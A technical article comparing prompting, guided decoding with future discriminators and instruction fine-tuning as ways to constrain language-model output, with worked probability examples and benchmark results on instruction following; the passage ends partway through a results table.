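# Prompting, guided decoding and instruction fine-tuning compared as ways to constrain what a language model says

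## What does it mean to constrain what a model says?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, a conversation or the opening of a story, it produces a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Research on controllable text generation tries to make the finished continuation meet a condition, called a constraint, such as containing no toxic language, using at most five words or taking a particular grammatical form. Developers mostly impose a constraint by stating it in the prompt (the text the model receives), adjusting the model's probabilities while it generates, or training the model further on example texts that meet the constraint.

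Text that meets a constraint must also be fluent, helpful and varied, as Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*. A chatbot that answered every message with "Good morning" would never produce anything toxic, but its replies would be neither helpful nor varied.

### How a model produces text

At each step the model takes the text so far, called the prefix, and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car"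 become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

A decoding rule then picks one token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "car" turns up about one time in ten. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "cat". Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax makes sampling more predictable if the temperature is below one and more varied if it is above one. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the step repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

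Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A language model therefore assigns a probability to every possible finished text, although it computes probabilities only for the next token. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, the most probable continuation of A has probability 0.5, and the most probable continuation of B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, although starting with B could have led to one of probability 0.36. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, names this as the main drawback of greedy decoding, which is still widely used.

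The same gap affects constraints, because they apply to the finished text, while the model generates that text one token at a time and does not revise earlier tokens.

### When a check becomes possible

For some constraints, a simple program can check whether any prefix has already failed. If the constraint bans a word, a prefix that contains the word has failed. Text in JSON, a strict data format that other programs read, must begin with an opening brace or bracket, so any other first token violates the constraint, as Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. Constraints like these permit a hard mask, a rule that gives zero probability to any token that would make compliance impossible. The check still covers only failures that are already certain, so a model can open one legal brace after another and reach the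 length limit without closing any of them.

A rule can check other constraints only once the text is complete. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) asked models for continuations with exactly two verbs, among other structural requirements. The prefix "I saw her duck" contains one verb if the next word is "pond" and two if the next words are "under the table", so a count taken halfway through may be wrong. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models*. They wanted sentences in which an "-ing" verb follows "enjoy", as in "I enjoy cycling", and they used two tests. A fast one looks for the string "enjoy" at every step. A slower one parses the sentence at the end to confirm that the "-ing" verb belongs to "enjoy", which rules out "enjoy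 something".

No adequate rule exists for tone, toxicity or irony, so a person or a program trained on people's decisions has to judge them. Ashok and Póczos paid three crowd workers to score each text from 1 to 10. Automatic classifiers also return scores, and someone has to choose the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no.

Liang and colleagues divide control more coarsely, into "hard" control of content and structure and "soft" control of attributes such as sentiment. When a constraint can be checked matters more for comparing methods, because a method that intervenes halfway through a sentence needs some signal at that point.

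The sorting also depends on the tools available. Glandorf, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots*, trained a separate classifier to detect each grammatical construction, although rules might seem sufficient for that task. McCurdy and colleagues wrote rules to steer the model, then used a different language model to decide whether the construction was present. Both teams took their constructions from the English Grammar Profile, a catalogue of 1,222 grammar skills arranged by learners' level. Some of its entries are open to dispute. For example, one is "but" introducing an unexpected contrast, and two competent readers may disagree about what is unexpected. A satisfaction rate, the share of requested constraints that a set of texts meets, therefore depends on who or what judges the texts.

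### The target distribution

Many different distributions over texts comply every time, including the one that yields nothing but "Good morning". The obvious ideal is the one that alters the model no more than the constraint requires. Let p(x) be the probability that the base model, the model before anyone steers it, gives to text x. Let φ(x) be 1 if x complies and 0 if it does not. The target distribution is then

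π(x) = p(x) φ(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y) φ(y) over all possible texts y. Z is simply the base model's own chance of complying. The formula strikes out every text that fails and multiplies the probability of every other text by the same factor, 1/Z.

Complying texts keep their relative odds because the factor is the same for all of them. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that makes a sentence placing the first cultivation of potatoes in South America 100 times as probable as one placing it in Africa. If both sentences comply, the ratio is still 100 under the target, so the target preserves what the model has learned about potatoes.

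Dang and colleagues show with a small example how a hard mask departs from this ideal. A model writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. Either first digit is allowed, so the mask leaves each with probability one half. If the first digit is 1, the other two must be 0, so the text 100 has probability one half. If the first digit is 0, the text can be 010 or 001, each with probability one quarter.

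| Text | Base model | Hard mask | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The five others together | 5/8 | 0 | 0 |

With the mask, the output always satisfies the constraint, but 100 becomes twice as likely as each alternative, even though neither the base model nor the constraint makes it more likely.

### How far a constraint moves the model

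To say that the target changes the model least, we need a measure of change. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q‖p), which is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over texts x drawn from q. It is measured in nats and is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, define the problem as finding the distribution with the smallest divergence from the base model among all those that meet the constraint. When the constraint applies to each individual text, the solution is the target distribution above.

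The proof is short. Take any distribution q that always complies. Every text it can produce has φ(x) = 1, and for such texts p(x) = Z π(x). So ln(q(x)/p(x)) equals ln(q(x)/π(x)) − ln Z, and averaging over q gives

D(q‖p) = D(q‖π) − ln Z.

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only if q is the target. So no distribution that always complies can be closer to the base model than −ln Z, and only the target is that close. With the three digits, Z is 3/8, so the minimum is 0.98 nats. The hard mask's distribution is 1.04 nats from the base model.

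−ln Z therefore measures how demanding a constraint is. It is 0.69 nats for a constraint that the base model already meets half the time. Kim and colleagues measured two constraints that are met much less often. When Gemma-2B, a small Google model, wrote 30-token texts from an empty prompt, about 0.23% of them contained the string "amazing", which gives a −ln Z of 6.07 nats. In the second test, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories continued a gloomy opening. In 0.5% of attempts, its final sentence scored above 0.98 for positivity on a sentiment classifier, which gives 5.3 nats. Even a method that put "amazing" into only nine texts out of ten would have to move the model by at least 5.1 nats.

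Divergence measures distance from the base model, not quality, so a large divergence may be welcome if the base model writes badly. The target also depends on the accuracy of φ. If a classifier mistakes sarcasm for praise, for example, the target will include sarcastic texts.

### Why every method approximates

Writing down the target distribution is much easier than generating text from it. One exact method is rejection sampling, which generates a text, checks it against the constraint, and starts again if it fails. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is the probability that a text from the model meets the constraint. Getting one text that contains "amazing" takes an average of 435 attempts.

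Generating from the target token by token would avoid the waste. The correct probability of each next token is proportional to a product of two factors:

(the base model's probability for the token) × (the chance that the base model, continuing from there, ends up complying).

In the three-digit example, two of the four possible endings comply after a first 0, but only one of four complies after a first 1, so 0 should come first twice as often. A hard mask replaces the second factor, the probability that the ending complies, with 1 whenever it is above zero. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) traces the distortion to the same omission.

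Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". A mask removes the word only when the model would otherwise produce it, perhaps after "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", so the sentence has to end less naturally. Under the target distribution, that opening would have been less probable from the start.

The second factor involves every possible continuation, and McCurdy and colleagues note that computing it is generally intractable. Kim and colleagues prove a stronger result, assuming that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly. They show that for some base models and constraints, both quick to compute, no comparably quick next-token model matches the target. In their proof, the base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed answer, and φ checks the answer.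 The target then contains only puzzles with valid answers, so a next-token model that matched it would have to separate soluble puzzles from insoluble ones before writing any answer. The theorem rules out a general method for building quick models that match the target, but it concerns the worst case, and a few simple constraints, such as a required opening phrase, avoid the difficulty.

### Where the three methods act

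Prompting adds an instruction to the input, so the base model's distribution over texts is conditioned on both the conversation and the instruction. If the instruction works, the model is more likely to comply. The weights (the numbers set by training) and the decoding rule don't change. Prompting doesn't rule out texts that fail to comply, and it may change the relative probabilities of those that do.

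Guided decoding leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts its probabilities during decoding, using an estimate of the missing second factor. The estimate often comes from a future discriminator, a classifier that reads a prefix and predicts whether the finished text will comply. If the estimate were perfect, multiplying the two factors and sampling would reproduce the target distribution exactly. Real systems deviate from the target because their estimates contain errors.

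Instruction fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on pairs of an instruction and a text that obeys it. Kim and colleagues point out that such training never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, so a forbidden word remains possible, however unlikely. Training on the base model's own texts, filtered for compliance, moves the model towards the target, while texts from elsewhere also teach it whatever else they have in common. Glandorf and colleagues took their examples from collections of dialogues, and their model learned to respond like the speakers in those dialogues as well as to use the target grammar.

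Their study is the most direct comparison of the three methods because it ran them all on one task. A chatbot had to continue a conversation with a learner of English and use up to six specified constructions. The prompt named the constructions even when the researchers used guided decoding or fine-tuning, so the study measures what those methods add to an instruction, not what they do without one. The study used greedy decoding throughout, so it did not sample from the target distribution, which is instead a guide to how the methods shift probabilities. McCurdy and colleagues later rescored the same replies with a different judge.

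The choice between the methods depends on four things. The first is reliability, which covers the satisfaction rate and whether the method can guarantee compliance or only make it more likely. The second is side effects on relevance, correctness or variety; Glandorf and colleagues had a language model rate each reply on four scales of quality. The third is how much labelled data and training the method needs beforehand and how long each reply takes, since their chatbot had to keep pace with a learner reading 70 to 90 words a minute. The fourth is how the methods combine. Prompting acts on the input, guided decoding on the probabilities and fine-tuning on the weights, so a developer can use several at once. The study included one such hybrid, which applied guided decoding to the fine-tuned model.

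## How far does an instruction in the prompt go?

A model trained only to continue text may follow the request "Write a sentence without the letter e" with another such request, as if it were completing a worksheet. Chat models carry out the request because their developers trained them further on instructions and suitable responses. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes two early demonstrations. After training on more than 60 tasks phrased as instructions, FLAN, a model with 137 billion weights, outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on 20 of 25 unfamiliar tasks. People also preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, although InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion weights.

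Adding "use exactly five words" to the prompt makes a model trained this way more likely to answer in five words, but no program checks the reply against the instruction. The only way to find out how often replies break the rule is to measure it.

### Five grammar points

*A Framework for Proficiency-Aligned Grammar Practice in LLM-Based Dialogue Systems* (Ribeiro-Flucht, Chen and Meurers, 2025) measured how much an instruction adds in a chatbot that tutors learners of English at level A2, the second of six levels on the European scale. Five models played the tutor, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the learner. The learner tested the tutors by making grammar mistakes in one run, asking "What does that mean?" in another and answering "I don't know" in a third.

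The basic prompt contained a role, a topic and a request for short, simple sentences, but didn't name the grammar point. For "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb, for example, it only suggested a conversation about enjoyable hobbies. The detailed template named the construction, described the skill, gave examples such as "I enjoy eating" and explained the exercise. It also included lines for the tutor to imitate, such as "I enjoy reading. What do you enjoy doing?" The other four grammar points were adverbs of degree ("really important"), the past simple, the present simple with adverbs of frequency ("usually") and "it" as an empty subject, as in remarks about the weather.

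The satisfaction rates come from 25 question-and-answer exercises in which every tutor reply was supposed to contain the target. Each model wrote 625 replies per prompt. POLKE, a program that labels grammatical constructions, checked the replies for the target. McCurdy and colleagues later used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to check the same replies from four of the five tutors, and those figures are in brackets.

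| Tutor model | Basic prompt (%) | Detailed template (%) | Template, with failed replies rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 (32.6) | 78.4 (77.6) | – |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 28.0 | 69.4 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 (31.7) | 91.4 (84.8) | 96.3 (85.8) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.2 (28.6) | 87.8 (81.0) | 95.0 (84.2) |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 (25.8) | 80.5 (75.0) | 91.5 (81.1) |

By both judges' scores, the template more than doubled the rate for every model they both scored. But these constraints were easy. Because the basic prompt doesn't mention the target, its column estimates Z, the chance that the model complies unprompted. A Z of 0.37 corresponds to a −ln Z of about 1 nat, against 6 nats for getting the word "amazing" into a short text. The experiment therefore shows that an instruction can make a model use a common construction nearly every time, but it gives little evidence about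 rare ones. Newer models do well on rare ones too. GPT-5.4 produced well over 90% of the targets at most levels of the full English Grammar Profile. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the examples from that of naming the construction, because the template added both.

The template also simplified the tutors' English. In Llama 3.3 70B's replies, the share of constructions above level B1, which is one level beyond the learner's, fell from 7.0% to 1.4%. But the replies fitted the conversation slightly less well. Human raters' average score for the same model dropped from 4.9 to 4.3 out of 5, although GPT-4o's stayed at 4.5.

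### Checking and regenerating

The last column of the table shows prompting with an added check. POLKE inspected each reply, and if the target was missing or the grammar was too advanced, the tutor model was shown its reply and asked to rephrase it. Resending the original prompt would probably have produced much the same reply, because the tutors ran at temperature zero. Ribeiro-Flucht and colleagues allowed one rewrite per reply, to limit the delay, and tested this only on the three best models.

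By POLKE's count, rewriting eliminated 56% to 59% of the failures that remained under the template, compared with 7% to 24% by GPT-5-nano's count. The gap probably arose because POLKE both triggered the rewrites and scored the results. If POLKE wrongly accepts a certain kind of sentence, a rewrite that produces such a sentence counts as a success. Ribeiro-Flucht and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. GPT-5-nano also makes mistakes, but they did not affect which replies the tutors rewrote. Anyone who regenerates failed texts needs a second judge to measure the improvement.

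Regeneration would be very effective if the checker were perfect and the attempts were independent. A model that complies with probability p succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so one retry would raise an 85% compliance rate to 98%. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because a model is more likely than average to fail on a request it has already failed once.

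### The wording of an instruction

Models can follow the same instruction more or less often depending on how it is worded. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models 100 short factual or explanatory requests and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Across eleven models, answers had the required length 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words", and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". In a follow-up test, the rate was 18.7% with the worst phrasing, "Use no word count except N".

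Negation alone can't explain the differences between phrasings. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain version, at 50.1%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" contains no negation, but nine models scored 36.7% on it, compared with 54.9% on the plain version. Obscurity doesn't explain the differences either. All five people who assessed "Your answer should have no length other than N words" understood it as a demand for exactly N words, yet it scored 12.2 points below the plain version.

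The best phrasing also varies with the constraint. When the instruction required a particular keyword exactly once, six models complied 77.4% of the time with positive wording and 44.3% with "avoid" wording. In most of the extra failures, the models left the keyword out. When the reply had to be a JSON object and nothing else, "avoid" wording did best, though it raised compliance only from 13.1% to 20.6%. A developer therefore has to test several wordings on the model and constraint in question.

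Rankings of models also change with the wording. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came first of eleven with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N". Kutomanov reviews a related test by Dong and colleagues, who counted a task as passed only if the model succeeded on all of several close variants. Even the score of GPT-5, the most robust model, fell by 18.3%.

### Single constraints in the models of 2026

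The best-known test of checkable instructions, IFEval (2023), has 25 types of constraint, such as "write more than 400 words". Mao and Chen (2026) point out in *IFHierBench* that leading models now exceed 80% on it, as do some with fewer than ten billion weights. A newer test, IFBench, uses 58 constraints chosen to be unfamiliar. Grok 4.3 ranks first in the *IFBench Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with 83.3%, so even the leader fails about a sixth of the test.

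Exact lengths are among the hardest single constraints. Mao and Chen included them in longer prompts and measured how often seven models produced the required number of characters, words or sentences:

| Model | Exact characters (%) | Exact words (%) | Exact sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.8 | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.2 | 87.2 | 95.7 |
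| Gemma 4 26B | 32.3 | 46.7 | 70.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.8 | 48.6 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5 | 37.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 24.1 | 47.8 | 66.9 |

Every model has the most trouble with character counts. One reason may be that a token often covers a whole word, so its letters are not separate units for the model. Mao and Chen also suggest that because IFEval includes word counts but no exact character counts, developers have probably trained their models less on counting characters exactly.

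GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with reasoning set to high, so they wrote intermediate work before the final reply. A model can use this step to draft a sentence, count its words and correct it. Zhan and colleagues switched reasoning off for GPT-5.5, which may partly explain why the models in their study did much worse on exact word counts. The tasks also differed, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

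Models follow a loose length limit much more reliably than an exact one, whether or not they reason before replying. When Zhan and colleagues accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, six models complied 89.4% of the time. Exact character counts remain unreliable in all but the best models, as do exact word counts when the model replies without reasoning. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and its successors may have narrowed the remaining gap.

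Counting can also break down suddenly. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested whether models could count items already present in the prompt. Claude Fable 5 was right at almost every length up to 317 items and then failed within a narrow range of lengths. Another leading model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. A few successful trials at one length or in one format are therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed at another.

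### Several instructions at once

Prompts often contain several requirements. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints that a program could check. One task was to write an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight characters and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". On average, the models met a single constraint 70.7% of the time. When given eight, they met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

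Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, which explains much of this collapse, since a model's chance of meeting a whole list is then roughly the product of its chances of meeting each item. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time will meet seven together 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). To meet ten together 90% of the time, it needs about 99% on each. Each added constraint also reduces the average success rate on individual constraints to about 92% of its previous value.

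GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, fell below a 50% chance of meeting every constraint when given seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below 50% at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Compliance fell about twice as fast for structural constraints as for constraints on word choice. It fell most for constraints that required the model to keep track of something throughout the text, and little for those that required a single decision, such as including a given word.

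Letting the models correct their own answers, or taking the best of five attempts, extended the list of constraints they could manage by only one or two, and asking for a plan beforehand didn't extend it at all. A model with a 5.7% chance of satisfying a list of eight constraints has only a 25% chance of doing so at least once in five independent attempts. Improving the success rate on each constraint helps far more, because the improvement multiplies along the list.

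These limits depend heavily on what counts as an instruction and what counts as success. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5, a meaningless text and rules of the form "replace this word with that one". The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules. These rules were far simpler than a ban on a letter, and the score counted each replacement separately, so a reply with a few errors still scored well.

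How often models appear to follow instructions also depends on how their answers are judged. In a study by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov reviews, models received ten instructions at once. The share of answers rated as following all ten was 65.7% when a language model judged them and 21.3% when a program checked the same requirements.

### Nested instructions

Some instructions apply only to part of a text. A prompt may ask for a report with three sections, where the summary section has two subsections and one of these, "Highlights", is a single sentence containing "YoY" (year on year). Mao and Chen built 600 prompts with up to three levels of nesting and wrote programs that located each part before checking it. They based the formats on 1,232 prompt templates from published software. About two-thirds of the templates that specified a format contained at least one nested part.

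GPT-5.5 met every constraint in 86.7% of prompts without nesting, 49.3% of those with one level of nesting and 35.3% of those with three. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 78.7%, 42.0% and 22.7%. None of the other five models exceeded 6% at three levels. An error in an outer layer is especially harmful, because when a section is missing, every requirement inside it also fails.

Depth may not explain the whole decline, because the deeper prompts also contained more constraints. Between two and three levels, GPT-5.5's success on individual constraints rose from 59.7% to 66.9%, while its success on whole prompts fell from 43.3% to 35.3%. Having more constraints to satisfy could explain that pattern as well as any special difficulty with the third level. The steep fall at the first level is harder to explain that way, because GPT-5.5's success on individual constraints also dropped there,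 from 95.2% to 59.8%.

### Long conversations

Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, a text that precedes the conversation and is meant to govern all of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long such instructions last. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they asked one copy a test question and scored its answer with a program. Both LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within the eight rounds. The LLaMA model even began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the conversation.

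Li and colleagues suspected that models follow the system prompt less as a conversation goes on because of the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In a smaller LLaMA model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped from one turn to the next. This is only a correlation, but when they artificially increased that share, the model balanced obedience and general performance better than with two alternative methods, which gives the explanation some support.

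Newer models still drift, but more slowly. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) took constraints from real users' chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested eleven models in 50-turn conversations. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy fell by 26% with one constraint from the start, by 38% with three from the start, and by 63% with three introduced one after another. The last figure overstates the effect of time because it compares one active constraint at the beginning with three at the end. But once all three were active, accuracy was still lower than in conversations that had begun with three.

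The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single constraint and 40% when constraints accumulated. It is one of Google's smaller models, and the study didn't include the largest commercial ones.

When the user replaced the old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So a model can still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but it has trouble with instructions given many turns earlier, which suggests repeating them. In a 20-turn test that Kutomanov reviews, the share of requirements that models met rose by 22.3 points when all the requirements were listed again at the end of the input.

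### Conflicting instructions

Repetition helps less if the user's later requests contradict the original instruction. The system prompt is supposed to take priority over the user, but *IHDec* (2026) found that models followed it less often when the two conflicted. The decline was worst in conversations where the user contradicted the system prompt twice, even though the tested method marked the system prompt's priority in the model's input. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier evidence that appeals to authority or expertise can influence models more than such formal priorities.

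A later request can lead a model to break an earlier instruction without explicitly contradicting it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models a research brief with fixed limits, then pressed them to improve their proposals over six turns with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". When asked in a separate copy of the conversation, the models could restate the limits almost perfectly, yet many of their proposals broke them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of conversations that ended this way ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

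Claude Opus 4.6 classed 91% of these cases as merely stretching a limit and the rest as more serious. Human raters were stricter and found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn. Adherence fell significantly less when the user just said "Continue," so the number of turns was not the main cause.

The limits stayed in the models' context throughout, and the models could restate them when asked, so forgetting can't explain the violations. Fading attention may still contribute, since asking about the limits draws the model's attention back to them. Kruthof also had the models review the brief after the second and fourth turns. This reduced violations in some models but not others, and average adherence under pressure hardly changed.

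## How does decoding with a future discriminator work?

An instruction affects the next token only through the model's processing of the prompt. Guided decoding adds a separate check at every step. *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) introduced the version that Glandorf and colleagues later adapted for their grammar chatbot.

### From Bayes' rule to the next token

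Let h(prefix) be the probability that the base model, continuing from a given prefix, produces a text that complies. If we knew in advance that the finished text would comply, Bayes' rule would give the next token v the probability

p(v | prefix, complies) = p(v | prefix) · h(prefix + v) / h(prefix).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the decoder can leave it out and rescale the remaining products to sum to one.

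Repeating this step reproduces the target distribution. The probability of a whole text x with n tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step, which is

p(x) · [h(x₁) / h(start)] · [h(x₁x₂) / h(x₁)] · … · [h(x₁…xₙ) / h(x₁…xₙ₋₁)].

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving p(x) · h(x) / h(start). For a finished text, h(x) is 1 if the text complies and 0 otherwise, so it equals φ(x). h(start) is the base model's overall chance of complying, which is Z. The product is therefore p(x) φ(x) / Z, the target distribution. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the same next-token formula for texts that must obey a formal grammar, and identifies it as a form of Doob's h-transform, a standard tool in the theory of random processes.

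A decoder with the exact h would therefore sample from the target in a single pass per text. Because h is usually intractable, FUDGE uses a future discriminator to estimate it.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot's reply must contain "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb, and it has written "On Sundays I" so far. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the next token can only be "like", "enjoy" or "usually". The base model gives "like" the highest probability, but that would probably lead to something such as "like to read", which doesn't meet the requirement. After "enjoy", an "-ing" verb is very likely, though the sentence could continue "enjoy a long breakfast". After "usually", the reply could still meet the requirement or miss it.

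| Next token | Base probability | Discriminator's score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| enjoy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.46 |
| usually | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.41 |

The products sum to 0.195, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. If the scores are exact, 0.195 is the chance that the base model's unguided continuation of "On Sundays I" complies. Greedy decoding would now pick "enjoy" instead of "like". "Usually" remains almost as probable, because the base model gives it a high probability and "On Sundays I usually enjoy cycling" is still possible.

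If the discriminator overrates "usually" and scores it 0.60, the products become 0.025, 0.090 and 0.240, and the new probabilities are 0.07 for "like", 0.25 for "enjoy" and 0.68 for "usually". Greedy decoding then picks "usually". If the decoder used the discriminator only at this step and the base model finished the reply alone, the mistaken score would lower the share of sampled replies that comply from 50% to 37%.

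A single mistake need not make the reply fail, because the decoder intervenes again. If every later score were exact, every reply would still comply, but too many would begin "On Sundays I usually". Repeated mistakes do more harm, because a discriminator that overrates every continuation that postpones the construction can let the sentence end without it. McCurdy and colleagues point out that FUDGE, as used in the 2025 study, follows a single path through the text, so the decoder has no alternative draft to fall back on.

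A discriminator error that scales every candidate's score equally, such as halving all three, doesn't change the new probabilities, because only the ratios between the scores matter.

### Training on prefixes

A discriminator has to judge a sentence before it is complete, so Yang and Klein train it on incomplete sentences. They take a finished text, label it according to whether it complies, and give every prefix the same label. "On Sundays I enjoy baking" yields five training examples, all labelled "yes", from "On" to the whole sentence. "On Sundays I like tea" yields five examples labelled "no". The prefix "On Sundays I" appears once with each label. The best prediction for it is the share of "yes" labels among all the texts that begin with it, which is an estimate of h.

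The estimate is right for the base model only if the base model wrote the training texts. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues proved in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2024) that, under this condition and some technical assumptions, training converges to a stationary point of the error measured against the true values. For two of their three experiments, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million training texts from GPT-2 Medium, the model they wanted to steer. Glandorf and colleagues trained one discriminator per grammar skill on prefixes of labelled example sentences, drawn mainly from collections of dialogues. Their discriminators therefore estimate how sentences of that kind tend to end, which may differ from how Llama 3, their base model, would end them.

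Rare constraints are harder to learn because few training texts meet them. At the rate Kim and colleagues measured for "amazing" in Gemma-2B's texts, only about 23 of 10,000 samples would comply.

Predicting the future also distinguishes FUDGE from older forms of weighted decoding, which reward a token for its immediate contribution. In one of Yang and Klein's tests, a line of verse had to end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, the model wrote "pretty clear", because "clear" alone would have rhymed but come two syllables too early. In another test, a text about space mentioned "a mysterious ship" that then landed on "Earth". "Earth" was on the list of space words, but "ship" was not.

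Scoring every token in the vocabulary at every step would be slow, so Yang and Klein score only the 200 most probable under the base model. In their topic experiment, widening the list from 100 to 200 candidates improved the main score from 0.54 to 0.59, and 400 candidates brought it to 0.61. The decoder cannot choose a token outside the list, even if no other token would let the text meet the constraint. Because of this limit and the discriminator's errors, FUDGE cannot guarantee compliance.

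### Several constraints at once

To impose several constraints, a developer can train a discriminator for each and multiply their scores. In practice the decoder adds logarithms, which amounts to the same thing:

new score of v = log p(v | prefix) + log h₁(prefix + v) + log h₂(prefix + v) + …

No one has to train a new model for each combination of properties, and some combinations are too rare to learn from directly. GPT-2's 10 million texts contained practically no lines that would correctly complete a rhyming couplet. But they contained plenty of sentence endings, words with a given rhyme sound and text with a regular metre, so Yang and Klein could train a separate predictor for each property.

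The multiplication is correct only if the constraints are independent once the prefix and the candidate are fixed. Suppose half of a model's possible continuations use the past tense and the other half use the future tense. Multiplying the two scores gives a one in four chance of meeting both constraints, but the true chance is zero because no continuation uses both tenses. If every text that meets the first constraint also meets the second, the product counts the same requirement twice. These errors cancel if they affect all candidates equally, but nothing ensures that they do.

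Yang and Klein represented each topic by a list of words. A text about politics doesn't have to use every word on its list, so they needed a looser way to combine the discriminator's predictions. The discriminator estimates the chance that a particular word will appear later in the text. With N words on the list, the decoder adds (λ/N) times the sum of the N log-probabilities, which is the average result of requiring only about λ words chosen at random. They set λ to 4 after trying several values on a separate list of fantasy words.

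### The first experiments

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Medium had to complete the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the couplet's first line. A program checked whether the new line was in iambic pentameter (ten syllables with every second one stressed), rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence.

In the second, the model wrote 420 short texts on seven topics, starting from neutral openings such as "The issue focused on". Yang and Klein then counted how many different words from a second list of related words, which the decoder never saw, each text contained on average. They used a second list because a model could have scored well on the original topic list by reciting it.

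The third task was to translate transcripts of informal Spanish telephone conversations into more formal English. A classifier estimated the probability that each translation was formal.

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), an earlier alternative, also uses a classifier at each step. It adjusts the language model's internal activations to increase the classifier's score, whereas FUDGE changes only the final probabilities.

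| Method | Share of correct couplets | New topic words per text | Formality of translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
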